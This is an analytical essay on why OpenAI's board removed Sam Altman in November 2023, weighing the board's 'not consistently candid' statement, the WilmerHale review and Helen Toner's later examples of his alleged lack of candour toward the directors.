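# What the OpenAI board meant by saying Sam Altman was "not consistently candid"

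## The statement of 17 November 2023 and why it was called vague

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, has since said that for years Altman withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied (Fortune, 2024). Altman disputes her account, and he testified in 2026 that he had doubts that a lack of candour "was the full reason" for his removal, according to the Daily Journal.

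OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at all economically valuable mental work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, who answer to shareholders, OpenAI's directors were responsible for carrying out the mission. Most were independent, meaning they neither worked for the company nor held equity in it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no board seat.

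The board had six members that November, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. The other four removed both men from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI later called these four the "prior board". The independent directors had jobs elsewhere, so they depended on Altman, as chief executive, for much of what they knew about the company's products and safety work.

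That dependence is why candour mattered. A chief executive is candid with a board when he tells the directors what they need to know to do their job, including things they have not thought to ask about. He can fail by making a false statement, by creating a wrong impression with true statements, or by leaving out a fact the board needed. Omissions are usually the hardest to judge, because the accused can reply that the matter seemed too small to report, and the dispute is then about what the board had a right to expect. The phrase "not consistently candid" fits all of these failures equally well.

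### What the board wrote

OpenAI (2023) published the announcement on its website. Much of it is about the company's structure and the merits of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. Two sentences give the reason for Altman's removal.

In the first sentence, the directors said they had reached their decision through "a deliberative review process by the board". They did not say how long the review took, whom they had spoken to or whether Altman had been able to respond. They found that he was "not consistently candid" in his communications with the board. The word "consistently" implies more than one occasion, and "with the board" narrows the charge, because the directors did not accuse Altman of misleading customers, investors or the public. They described the effect on the board as "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities",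 which is the only indication of why this was serious enough to remove him. In the second sentence, they concluded that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI".

The announcement gives no example, date or subject for Altman's lack of candor, and it does not use the word "lie". Readers could take it to mean anything from concealing a fraud to being slow to pass on news. The law firm that later reviewed the removal found that the statement accurately recounted the board's reasons, so the main complaint left is that it was incomplete.

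Two days later, on the night of Sunday 19 November, all four directors signed a memo to staff saying that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They added that any chief executive must be "honest and transparent" with the board. This was closer to an accusation of dishonesty than anything in the first statement, but The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) noted that the directors again cited no specific incident.

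### The complaints

Reporters objected within hours. Robison (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* of a "vague insinuation of some kind of deceitfulness". O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI declined to tell the Associated Press what the alleged lack of candour was about. Two months later, the law firm Foley (2024) still found the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague".

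Microsoft learned of the removal one minute before the public did. Other investors found out from social media, and the Times reported that they heard nothing more from the board that weekend. Microsoft would not comment on the accusation against Altman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the partnership would continue, and within days he had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The investor Ron Conway called the removal "shocking" and "irresponsible" in remarks that Fortune (2023) quoted. Conway objected more to the dismissal than to its wording, and investors had money at stake that the directors had no duty to protect. OpenAI still needed that money and Microsoft's computing power, so the board could not easily rely on an explanation that satisfied only the directors.

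The employees' protest did the most damage. On Monday 20 November they sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of that day 747 of about 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the signatories telling the directors that, despite many requests for specific facts, "you have never provided any written evidence". They also complained that the board had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Toner did not retreat from that view when she spoke to the Wall Street Journal in December. The view was defensible for a board whose duty was to the mission, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose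 jobs depended on the company.

The nearly unanimous signatures are weak evidence about the charge against Altman. The employees attacked the process and the directors' competence, but they did not assert that Altman had been candid. Some also stood to make money from a coming sale of shares, as Toner later pointed out, and many did not want the company to collapse. The signatories included people who knew a good deal about the board's case. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal and had earlier sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman, signed and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part. Murati, whose name came first on the letter, had texted Altman in the early hours of that same Monday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s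 ouster*. The word "written" in the employees' complaint is therefore important, because the directors had by then explained themselves aloud to at least one senior executive.

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, had a similar experience after replacing Murati as interim chief executive on the Sunday night. In a post early on Monday, Shear (2023) wrote that the removal had been "handled very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. He added that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that it was "completely different" from any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not say what the reasoning was. Soon afterwards he was threatening to quit unless the directors told him more, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*. People familiar with the situation told reporters that he had been unable to get the detailed reasoning in writing.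 Most likely, he had heard a summary and wanted the documents behind it.

### The "malfeasance" memo and the rumours

Before Shear's arrival, the fullest explanation staff received came from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who was not on the board. On Saturday 18 November, after what he described as multiple conversations with the directors, he wrote to employees that the decision to fire Altman was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the memo in full.

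Lightcap's memo clears Altman of less than many people thought. It was about the company's practices, while the board's complaint concerned what Altman had told the directors. A chief executive could run an adequate safety process and still describe it wrongly to his board, which would then have a grievance about candour but not about safety. One of Toner's later allegations is of exactly this kind. Lightcap was also reporting other people's motives while trying to hold the company together, and he gave staff no example of the breakdown either.

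Because the board had not given a specific cause, outsiders proposed their own. Theories on the first day included OpenAI's rate of spending and a separate venture fund that Altman was said to be raising, and the journalist Kara Swisher reported a "misalignment" between the profit and nonprofit camps at the company. Sutskever added to the confusion at a staff meeting, where he defended the removal as a step needed if OpenAI was to build AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and some employees took him to mean that the company was moving too fast, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about dangerous AI.

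The most durable rumour was about a research project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which reportedly could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board before the removal about a discovery that might threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one of several factors in the removal. Other outlets immediately repeated the story. In Fortune, Hetzner (2023) wrote that a breakthrough "may have contributed" to Altman's removal.

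The evidence against the rumour is better. According to a summary in AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news site, that the directors had received no such letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. Casey Newton reported independently, in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, that the board "never received any such letter about Q*". All these sources are anonymous, but the denials are consistent with what Shear wrote under his own name on 20 November, before the rumour existed, and with what Toner said under her own name in December. The project was real, but only the original two sources tie it to the directors' decision.

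### Why the directors said so little

In her first interview after the crisis, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the board fired Altman over a lack of trust and that AI safety was not the issue, but she declined to give specifics, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*. On X she wrote that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", which restates the original announcement in slightly plainer words.

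The best-supported reason for the silence came out in 2025, in an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In a passage that Reece (2025) quotes, Hagey writes that the directors felt they "couldn't divulge" that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. They had also counted on Murati to steady the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. These aims conflicted, because Murati was the person best placed to tell employees that the complaints were real, and the board was hiding her part in them. Toner testified in 2026 that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. Murati, however, has said that she gave directors feedback when they asked for it, that Altman already knew all of it, and that she did not support his removal.

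The directors also believed that Altman would do everything in his power to stop them if he got any hint of their intentions, Toner said in the 2024 podcast interview transcribed in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*. They therefore told almost nobody beforehand except their lawyers. The four signed the document ending his employment on 16 November and announced it the next day, with no ally outside the boardroom ready to vouch for them. This secrecy helps explain why the firing was sudden, but it had served its purpose by Friday afternoon and cannot explain what the directors held back over the weekend. Toner mentions the lawyers only as people who knew in advance and does not say that they advised silence afterwards.

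The board's case was also hard to put in a press release. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that at the 2026 trial Toner described the cause as a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single act. In the podcast she had said that Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for any one incident. If the directors had named one incident, Altman could have responded to it, and the public would have judged the whole case by that incident. Toner did not give this as a reason for the short statement, though it would have been a sensible worry.

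Even so, the directors could have said more. They could not publish Murati's screenshots if they wanted to protect her, but they could have said what Altman had been less than candid about. Several of the examples that Toner gave in 2024 concerned what Altman himself had told the directors or kept from them. If they believed he had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, a sentence saying so need not have pointed to any executive. They could also have shown documents in confidence to Shear or Nadella, with names removed. The blogger Zvi, who thinks the removal was justified, argues in *OpenAI #12* that concern for Murati cannot explain why the directors failed to give Murati herself their reasons when they asked her to take over. Her texts suggest that they had told her their reasons by the Sunday night, when they were already replacing her. It is impossible to know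 whether more detail would have kept Altman out, since Nadella and most of the staff had strong reasons to want him back whatever the board could show, but it would have given them something definite to weigh.

### Altman's return

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Shear, who had held the post for about 72 hours, wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result", as Fortune (2023) reported. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

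## The law firm's review and what its summary says

The investigation that Altman had agreed to began on 8 December 2023. Taylor and Summers, acting as a Special Committee of the new board, interviewed several law firms and picked two partners at WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the lawyers' findings and gave Altman back his seat on the board.

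The summary is only a few paragraphs long and came from the Special Committee, the law firm's client. The public has never seen the firm's own account of its findings.

### How the lawyers worked

OpenAI said that WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, that board's advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. The lawyers examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board, and others that they found themselves. OpenAI did not name any witness or describe any document, so it is unclear whether the lawyers had the Sutskever memo or Murati's screenshots, or how they assessed them.

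Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he was unfit would have undone that deal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) quoted Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, as saying the inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff. Two of the three directors also had business ties to OpenAI. O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press pointed out that Taylor's new company, Sierra, and D'Angelo's Quora both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. Taylor and Summers later stressed that the prior board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Nobody has produced evidence that they steered the lawyers, but they did decide what to publish and had reasons to want the matter closed.

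### The findings

WilmerHale's main finding was that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman led to his removal. Lightcap had told staff something similar in November, when he blamed a breakdown in communication. Neither phrase assigns fault. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he has misled them or because they have grown suspicious without good cause, and OpenAI did not report which the lawyers thought had happened. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* is therefore right to reject some readers' view that "breakdown in trust" is a polite way of saying that Altman lied.

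The lawyers also concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This is the most useful finding on what the directors meant, because the lawyers had access to internal documents and found that a lack of candour was the directors' real reason. It does not establish that Altman had in fact lacked candour. The finding is also slightly at odds with the doubts he expressed about the stated reason in his 2026 testimony.

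WilmerHale also found that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This is good evidence against the Q* rumour and the popular theory that the directors were trying to slow the company down. The finding does not cover what Altman told the board, so it does not contradict the charge that he lacked candour, including any complaint that he misinformed the directors about safety procedures.

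The lawyers give one hint about the substance of the dispute. They say the directors believed their actions would "mitigate internal management challenges" and did not expect them to destabilize the company. The November statement does not mention management. Perhaps the directors' reasons were somewhat wider than the sentence they published, or perhaps they saw Altman's dealings with his executives and with the board as the same problem. Sutskever and Murati, who supplied much of the material against him, both worked under him, which fits either reading.

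WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted "on an abridged timeframe", without notice to key stakeholders, "without a full inquiry", and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. This fits the "deliberative review process" that the directors had announced in November only if "review" meant discussion among themselves. They did have such discussions, and Toner said in her podcast interview that by late October they were already talking "pretty seriously" about whether to fire him. But many people would take "review" to mean a somewhat formal inquiry. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) still reported in March 2024 that the firing had followed a prior review which found that Altman lacked candour. WilmerHale said the board's November statement was accurate about the decision and the reasons for it, but may not have been vouching for its description of the process.

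The lack of a hearing also matters to whether the charge was true. If Altman had innocent explanations for particular incidents, the directors decided without hearing them. Their fear that he would block the decision may be a good reason for having acted quickly, but it left the board with no record of putting the charges to Altman or of his answers. Such a record would have been very useful in the arguments since.

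### "Did not mandate removal"

The last finding has two halves. The prior board acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The first half is easy to satisfy, because a board can normally dismiss a chief executive simply for losing its confidence, without proving misconduct. The second half means only that Altman's conduct was not bad enough to leave the directors no choice. Conduct can fall well short of that and still be a good reason to fire someone. Sensible directors might disagree, for example, about whether an executive who repeatedly gives his board a wrong impression should be dismissed or sternly warned. "Did not mandate" is therefore a much weaker finding than "did not justify", and OpenAI reported no finding on whether the removal was justified.

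The statement that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal is weak evidence that the lawyers found no lies to the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, written by a non-lawyer, says that "mandate" probably meant a legal obligation, but could not establish whether lies of the kind alleged would create one. Boards usually have wide latitude in how they respond to dishonesty that is not criminal. The evaluation also suggests that law firms in these inquiries generally report facts and legal conclusions and leave other judgements to the client. If so, WilmerHale's silence on whether the directors were right to fire Altman is ordinary and should not count for or against him.

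More importantly, the summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board. The lawyers may have made one that the committee left out, found the evidence too mixed, or never been asked for one. We know only that OpenAI didn't announce a finding that he had been candid, though it would have had an obvious interest in doing so if the lawyers had made one.

The judgement that Altman should run the company came from the directors. They expressed "full confidence" in him and Brockman, and Taylor said they had "unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders. The board had only three voting directors before that day's appointments, so D'Angelo evidently agreed. His support is better evidence in Altman's favour than Taylor's or Summers's, because he had heard the original case against Altman and found it strong enough to vote to fire him. But he made this choice after almost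 the entire staff had threatened to leave, so he could have believed both that Altman had not been candid and that OpenAI could not do without him.

### How people reported it

Altman's return to the board made the findings look more favourable to him than they were. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) went further than the article's first sentence, in which the inquiry had cleared him only of wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal. Gerut noticed that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from, but still wrote that the review had found that the board should not have fired Altman. The wording does not support this, because conduct that "did not mandate" his removal could still have justified it. The headline of 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* added "but mystery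 remains", which was more accurate.

Taylor spoke more favourably of the prior board to reporters that day than the written summary had. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes him as saying that the review "concluded the board acted in good faith". The words "good faith" are not in the summary, so the Special Committee evidently left out at least one conclusion that favoured the people who had fired Altman. Acting in good faith means that the directors honestly believed in what they were doing, though they could still have been mistaken. Together with the finding that their statement was accurate, this conclusion makes it hard to maintain that they invented the charge of poor candour as a pretext. Taylor also called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", but "simply" understates the matter,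 given that the board's job was to supervise him.

Altman said he was pleased it was over and complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. He apologized for his part in a dispute with a former board member, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He did not concede that he had misled anyone.

In their own statement, Toner and McCauley wrote, "As we told the investigators, deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be ..." They did not name Altman or give an example, but they almost certainly meant him. The statement shows that WilmerHale heard the case against Altman in much stronger terms than "a breakdown in trust". The public was not told what the lawyers concluded about it.

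Along with the findings, OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. It also promised a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. OpenAI did not connect either measure to anything WilmerHale had found, but a hotline made sense after senior executives had secretly complained to directors about their chief executive.

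### The dispute over publication

In a May 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had "relayed few specifics" to justify its conclusion and had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public.

Taylor and Summers replied on 30 May, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* quotes parts of their reply. They wrote that they did "not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI and that their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review. They regretted that Toner kept raising issues that they believed the review had thoroughly examined, and they called Altman "highly forthcoming".

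This last remark deals directly with candour, but it is about the wrong period. Taylor and Summers became directors after the removal, so they could report at first hand only how Altman treated a board that had just reinstated him, when his behaviour was under close scrutiny. He may have been entirely open with them and less open with their predecessors. Citing a thorough review also helps little when the people who want to know its results cannot read them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the reply avoided the question of candour by attacking a claim the prior board had never made, that an immediate safety concern had led to the firing. He has a point, but Toner and McCauley had written about the regulation of AI as well as about Altman, so a reply to them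 could reasonably discuss safety.

The best defence of OpenAI's silence is that companies seldom publish such reports. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law in December 2023 that part of the appeal of these investigations is attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, and that publicizing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. OpenAI had particular reasons for caution in March 2024, because Musk was suing it and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating. But there are exceptions, such as the civil rights audit that the law firm Covington & Burling carried out for Starbucks and published. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, warned in the same article that if OpenAI were secretive it "would seem like they have something to hide". Two members of the prior board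 were right to complain about the lack of detail, although that board had also given little detail about its own decision, which made the decision look worse.

There may be no written report to publish. News stories in March 2024 referred to one, and OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report". But in April 2026 Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by The New Yorker, wrote that the inquiry had not produced a written report. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which said that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" on its progress and conclusions but never mentioned a document. A single second-hand sentence is weak evidence, but the reporters who referred to a report in 2024 may have assumed that a three-month inquiry by a large law firm would produce one.

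If the findings were only spoken, the directors' endorsements of Altman carry less weight. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* says that at least five directors, including the three who joined that March, presumably read the report and still backed him. Without a written report, those three would have depended largely on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers chose to tell them.

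Before the spring 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, Musk's lawyers asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. They presumably expected jurors to interpret "did not mandate removal" as the headline writers had.

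## What Helen Toner and the books by Hagey and Hao describe

Toner was the first member of the prior board to give concrete examples in public, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), a podcast interview published on 28 May. According to the host, Bilawal Sidhu, she had kept quiet on advice during the investigation. She gave four examples and said there were others she could not share. Toner knew first-hand what Altman had and had not told the directors, but she was a party to the dispute, had lost her seat over it, and could choose examples that suited her case.

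Sidhu sent Altman a transcript before publication, and Bret Taylor answered on OpenAI's behalf. Taylor said he was "disappointed" that Toner kept returning to the subject, and he cited WilmerHale's findings and the employees' support for Altman. He did not dispute any of the four examples.

Two books published in 2025 add detail. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, draws on more than 250 interviews, according to PrometheusRoot's *The Optimist*, a web page about the book. Karen Hao, who had reported for MIT Technology Review and the Wall Street Journal, based *Empire of AI* on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. Over 90 of them were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about the book in a Chinese business magazine. Both authors also used documents, and many of their sources are anonymous.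 Agreement between the books may not be independent confirmation, because very few people took part in the board's private conversations and both authors probably relied on some of the same people.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. In 2026 she repeated this under oath and added that she had come across screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

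Altman does not really deny it. In an interview quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, he said that ChatGPT was a low-key research release whose success nobody expected, and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months. He added that OpenAI had "of course talked a lot with our board about a release plan". His claim about low expectations is well supported. The Atlantic reported that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

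The release plan is a weaker defence. Hao writes that OpenAI's managers heard a rumour that autumn that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would soon release a chatbot. Instead of waiting for GPT-4, they put a new interface on an existing GPT-3.5 chat model in about two weeks. By her account, Anthropic had no plans for an early release. If she is right, OpenAI probably did not carry out the plan the board had discussed. The rush may explain why nobody told the directors, but they would have wanted to know that the company was hurrying out a product to beat a rival, because their job was to put the mission ahead of competition.

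The *Evaluation* argues that Altman's silence would clearly be misconduct only if the board had set a rule or expectation and he broke it, and it found no public evidence of one. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, has since testified that she and the "entire board" voiced "extreme concern" that the launch had happened without any communication with them. Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial, so her testimony calls for some caution. The complaint she described came after the launch, so it cannot show what Altman understood beforehand. But if he heard it, he could hardly have thought later that the board did not mind such omissions.

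Toner's own reaction was milder. She testified that she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that this led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. The failure to tell the board about the launch is therefore well supported, but it is poor evidence of an intention to deceive.

### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies under OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said he did not tell the board this, even though he "constantly" claimed to be an independent board member with no financial interest in the company. Altman was the chief executive, so she presumably used "independent" to mean having no money at stake.

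OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, given the company's unusual structure. It said it had "always intended for this to be temporary" and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. His ownership ended by April. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Both explanations could be true, but neither addresses Toner's complaint that he had not told the board.

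Toner's claim about Altman's financial interests is harder to assess. The *Evaluation* found no public statement by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his remark to a Senate committee in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was literally true. At the 2026 trial Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged that answer because Altman had an indirect interest through his investment in another company. Toner may have been thinking of things Altman told the directors in private.

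McCauley testified that directors were concerned about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed them and had recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Molo was asking about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman had invested in, so his answer may not cover the Startup Fund.

Even by OpenAI's account, the omission was significant, because the directors needed to know who legally controlled a fund that carried the company's name, and Altman could have told them in a sentence. It is much weaker evidence that he was enriching himself. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating OpenAI when the company denied that he stood to gain, so a false denial would have been very risky.

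### Safety approvals

In her third and vaguest example, Toner said that Altman "on multiple occasions" gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working. She did not say which processes or what he got wrong.

According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's book, Altman claimed that the company's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. This is apparently what Hao calls the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and that Altman did not tell the directors.

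Summaries of the book differ on Altman's part in the Indian test. Zvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead, while TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) faults him only for failing to disclose it. The difference matters more for judging his attitude to safety than for judging his candour, because in both versions he did not tell the directors that Microsoft had bypassed the review.

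Hao's account is consistent with Hagey's. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an excerpt from Hao's book in which the directors had learned that Altman "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a violation of the Deployment Safety Board's rules. That violation was probably the test in India.

According to Sarkariforms, McCauley testified under oath that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review before a launch in India. Hagey describes two separate incidents. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, and Altman allegedly told Murati that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Either McCauley or the reporter seems to have combined the two. Her testimony therefore supports the general complaint that Altman was unreliable about safety reviews, but does little to confirm what happened in India.

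If Hagey is right about the three enhancements, Altman made a false statement about safety, which the nonprofit's board existed to oversee. That would be a more serious failure than the silence over ChatGPT. It should also be the easiest allegation to check, because the safety board's records would presumably show what it had approved. Altman could have made an honest mistake. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so its early decisions may not have been very clear. Several mistakes would be harder to explain this way, but Toner has described the others only in general terms.

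### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper that compared the conduct of AI companies. According to 中国企业家杂志's summary of Hao's book, the paper argued that the launch of ChatGPT had increased competitive pressure in the industry, and contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot, Claude. It also praised OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4. Altman thought criticism from an OpenAI director would do more harm than criticism from an outsider. He had some reason to worry, because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company at the time.

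Altman was entitled to object to the paper and to argue that Toner should leave the board, but he is accused of misleading some directors about what others thought. The press accounts collected in the *Evaluation* vary in how strongly they word this accusation. In December 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had left one director with "a misleading perception" that another thought Toner should go. The New Yorker wrote that some directors felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal, and quoted an unnamed person who accused him of "lying about what other people thought". According to The New York Times, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, which McCauley said was "absolutely false". Toner said on the podcast that he "started lying to other board members" to push her out.

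Hagey and Hao both describe the same conversation between Altman and Sutskever. Hagey writes that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the paper, and she considers this Altman's most egregious lie. Hao writes that Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should go, and that Sutskever checked with that director, who denied having said it. She had not yet read the paper and had only suggested that Altman speak to Toner directly. The director was presumably McCauley.

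Hao's version allows for a misunderstanding, because Altman and McCauley had at least discussed the matter and perhaps he mistook her advice for sympathy. But suggesting that he talk to Toner is very different from agreeing that Toner should leave, and he had an obvious motive to exaggerate his support. It is also unclear exactly what he said to Sutskever. McCauley can say what she told Altman, but she did not hear him pass it on. He lied if he said that McCauley wanted Toner out, knowing that she did not, but he may only have been careless or too hopeful if he said that she would probably agree.

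The evidence is better now than it was in 2024. The *Evaluation* reached no firm conclusion on this episode, but found that the public evidence leaned slightly against an egregious attempt to mislead the board, partly because Toner was the only named person who said that Altman had lied. McCauley has since testified about the episode under oath, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as a lie to another director about her intentions. Altman's apology in March 2024 over a dispute with a former director was probably about this quarrel.

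### Power and safety as motives

According to both books, the directors came to distrust what Altman told them, and complaints from Sutskever and Murati helped them decide to fire him. Hao adds that the board depended on him so heavily in part because it had no systematic way of finding out what was happening inside the company. The office hours at which employees could talk to directors had lapsed during the pandemic.

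The accounts differ somewhat on motive. Hagey emphasizes control of the board, and in an interview summarized in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, she described "a year-long power struggle" over who should sit on it. Zvi points out that the board once had nine members and that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. With only six directors left, every seat mattered. Altman therefore had a reason to mislead people about Toner, but his opponents also had a reason to interpret his words in the worst way.

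Hao gives more weight to safety. The excerpt quoted by Slashdot describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency", and says Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". This is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not lead to Altman's removal. However, Sutskever could have thought OpenAI's existing products were safe enough but not trusted Altman with a far more powerful system.

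According to Hao, the directors also considered milder steps, including taking Brockman off the board. Toner proposed setting Altman more specific goals and assessing him after 12 months, but Sutskever replied that Altman would meet the goals and the management problems would remain. If this is accurate, the directors did not start out determined to fire Altman.

### Toner's argument from the pattern

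Toner has responded to people who find the examples thin by saying that the board never relied on any one of them. She said that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She testified in 2026 that the pattern of behaviour behind the removal related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley also testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Hao writes that even Sutskever saw no decisive piece of evidence in the material he and Murati had gathered.

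This is a reasonable argument for dismissing a chief executive. Directors cannot do their job if the chief executive they rely on for information repeatedly leaves out important facts, whether through deceit or carelessness. The argument also justifies the phrase "not consistently candid", but it does not establish Toner's stronger claim that Altman was in some cases "outright lying", which requires at least one statement that he knew was false. Of her four examples, only the safety approvals and the dispute over her seat are likely to include such a statement.

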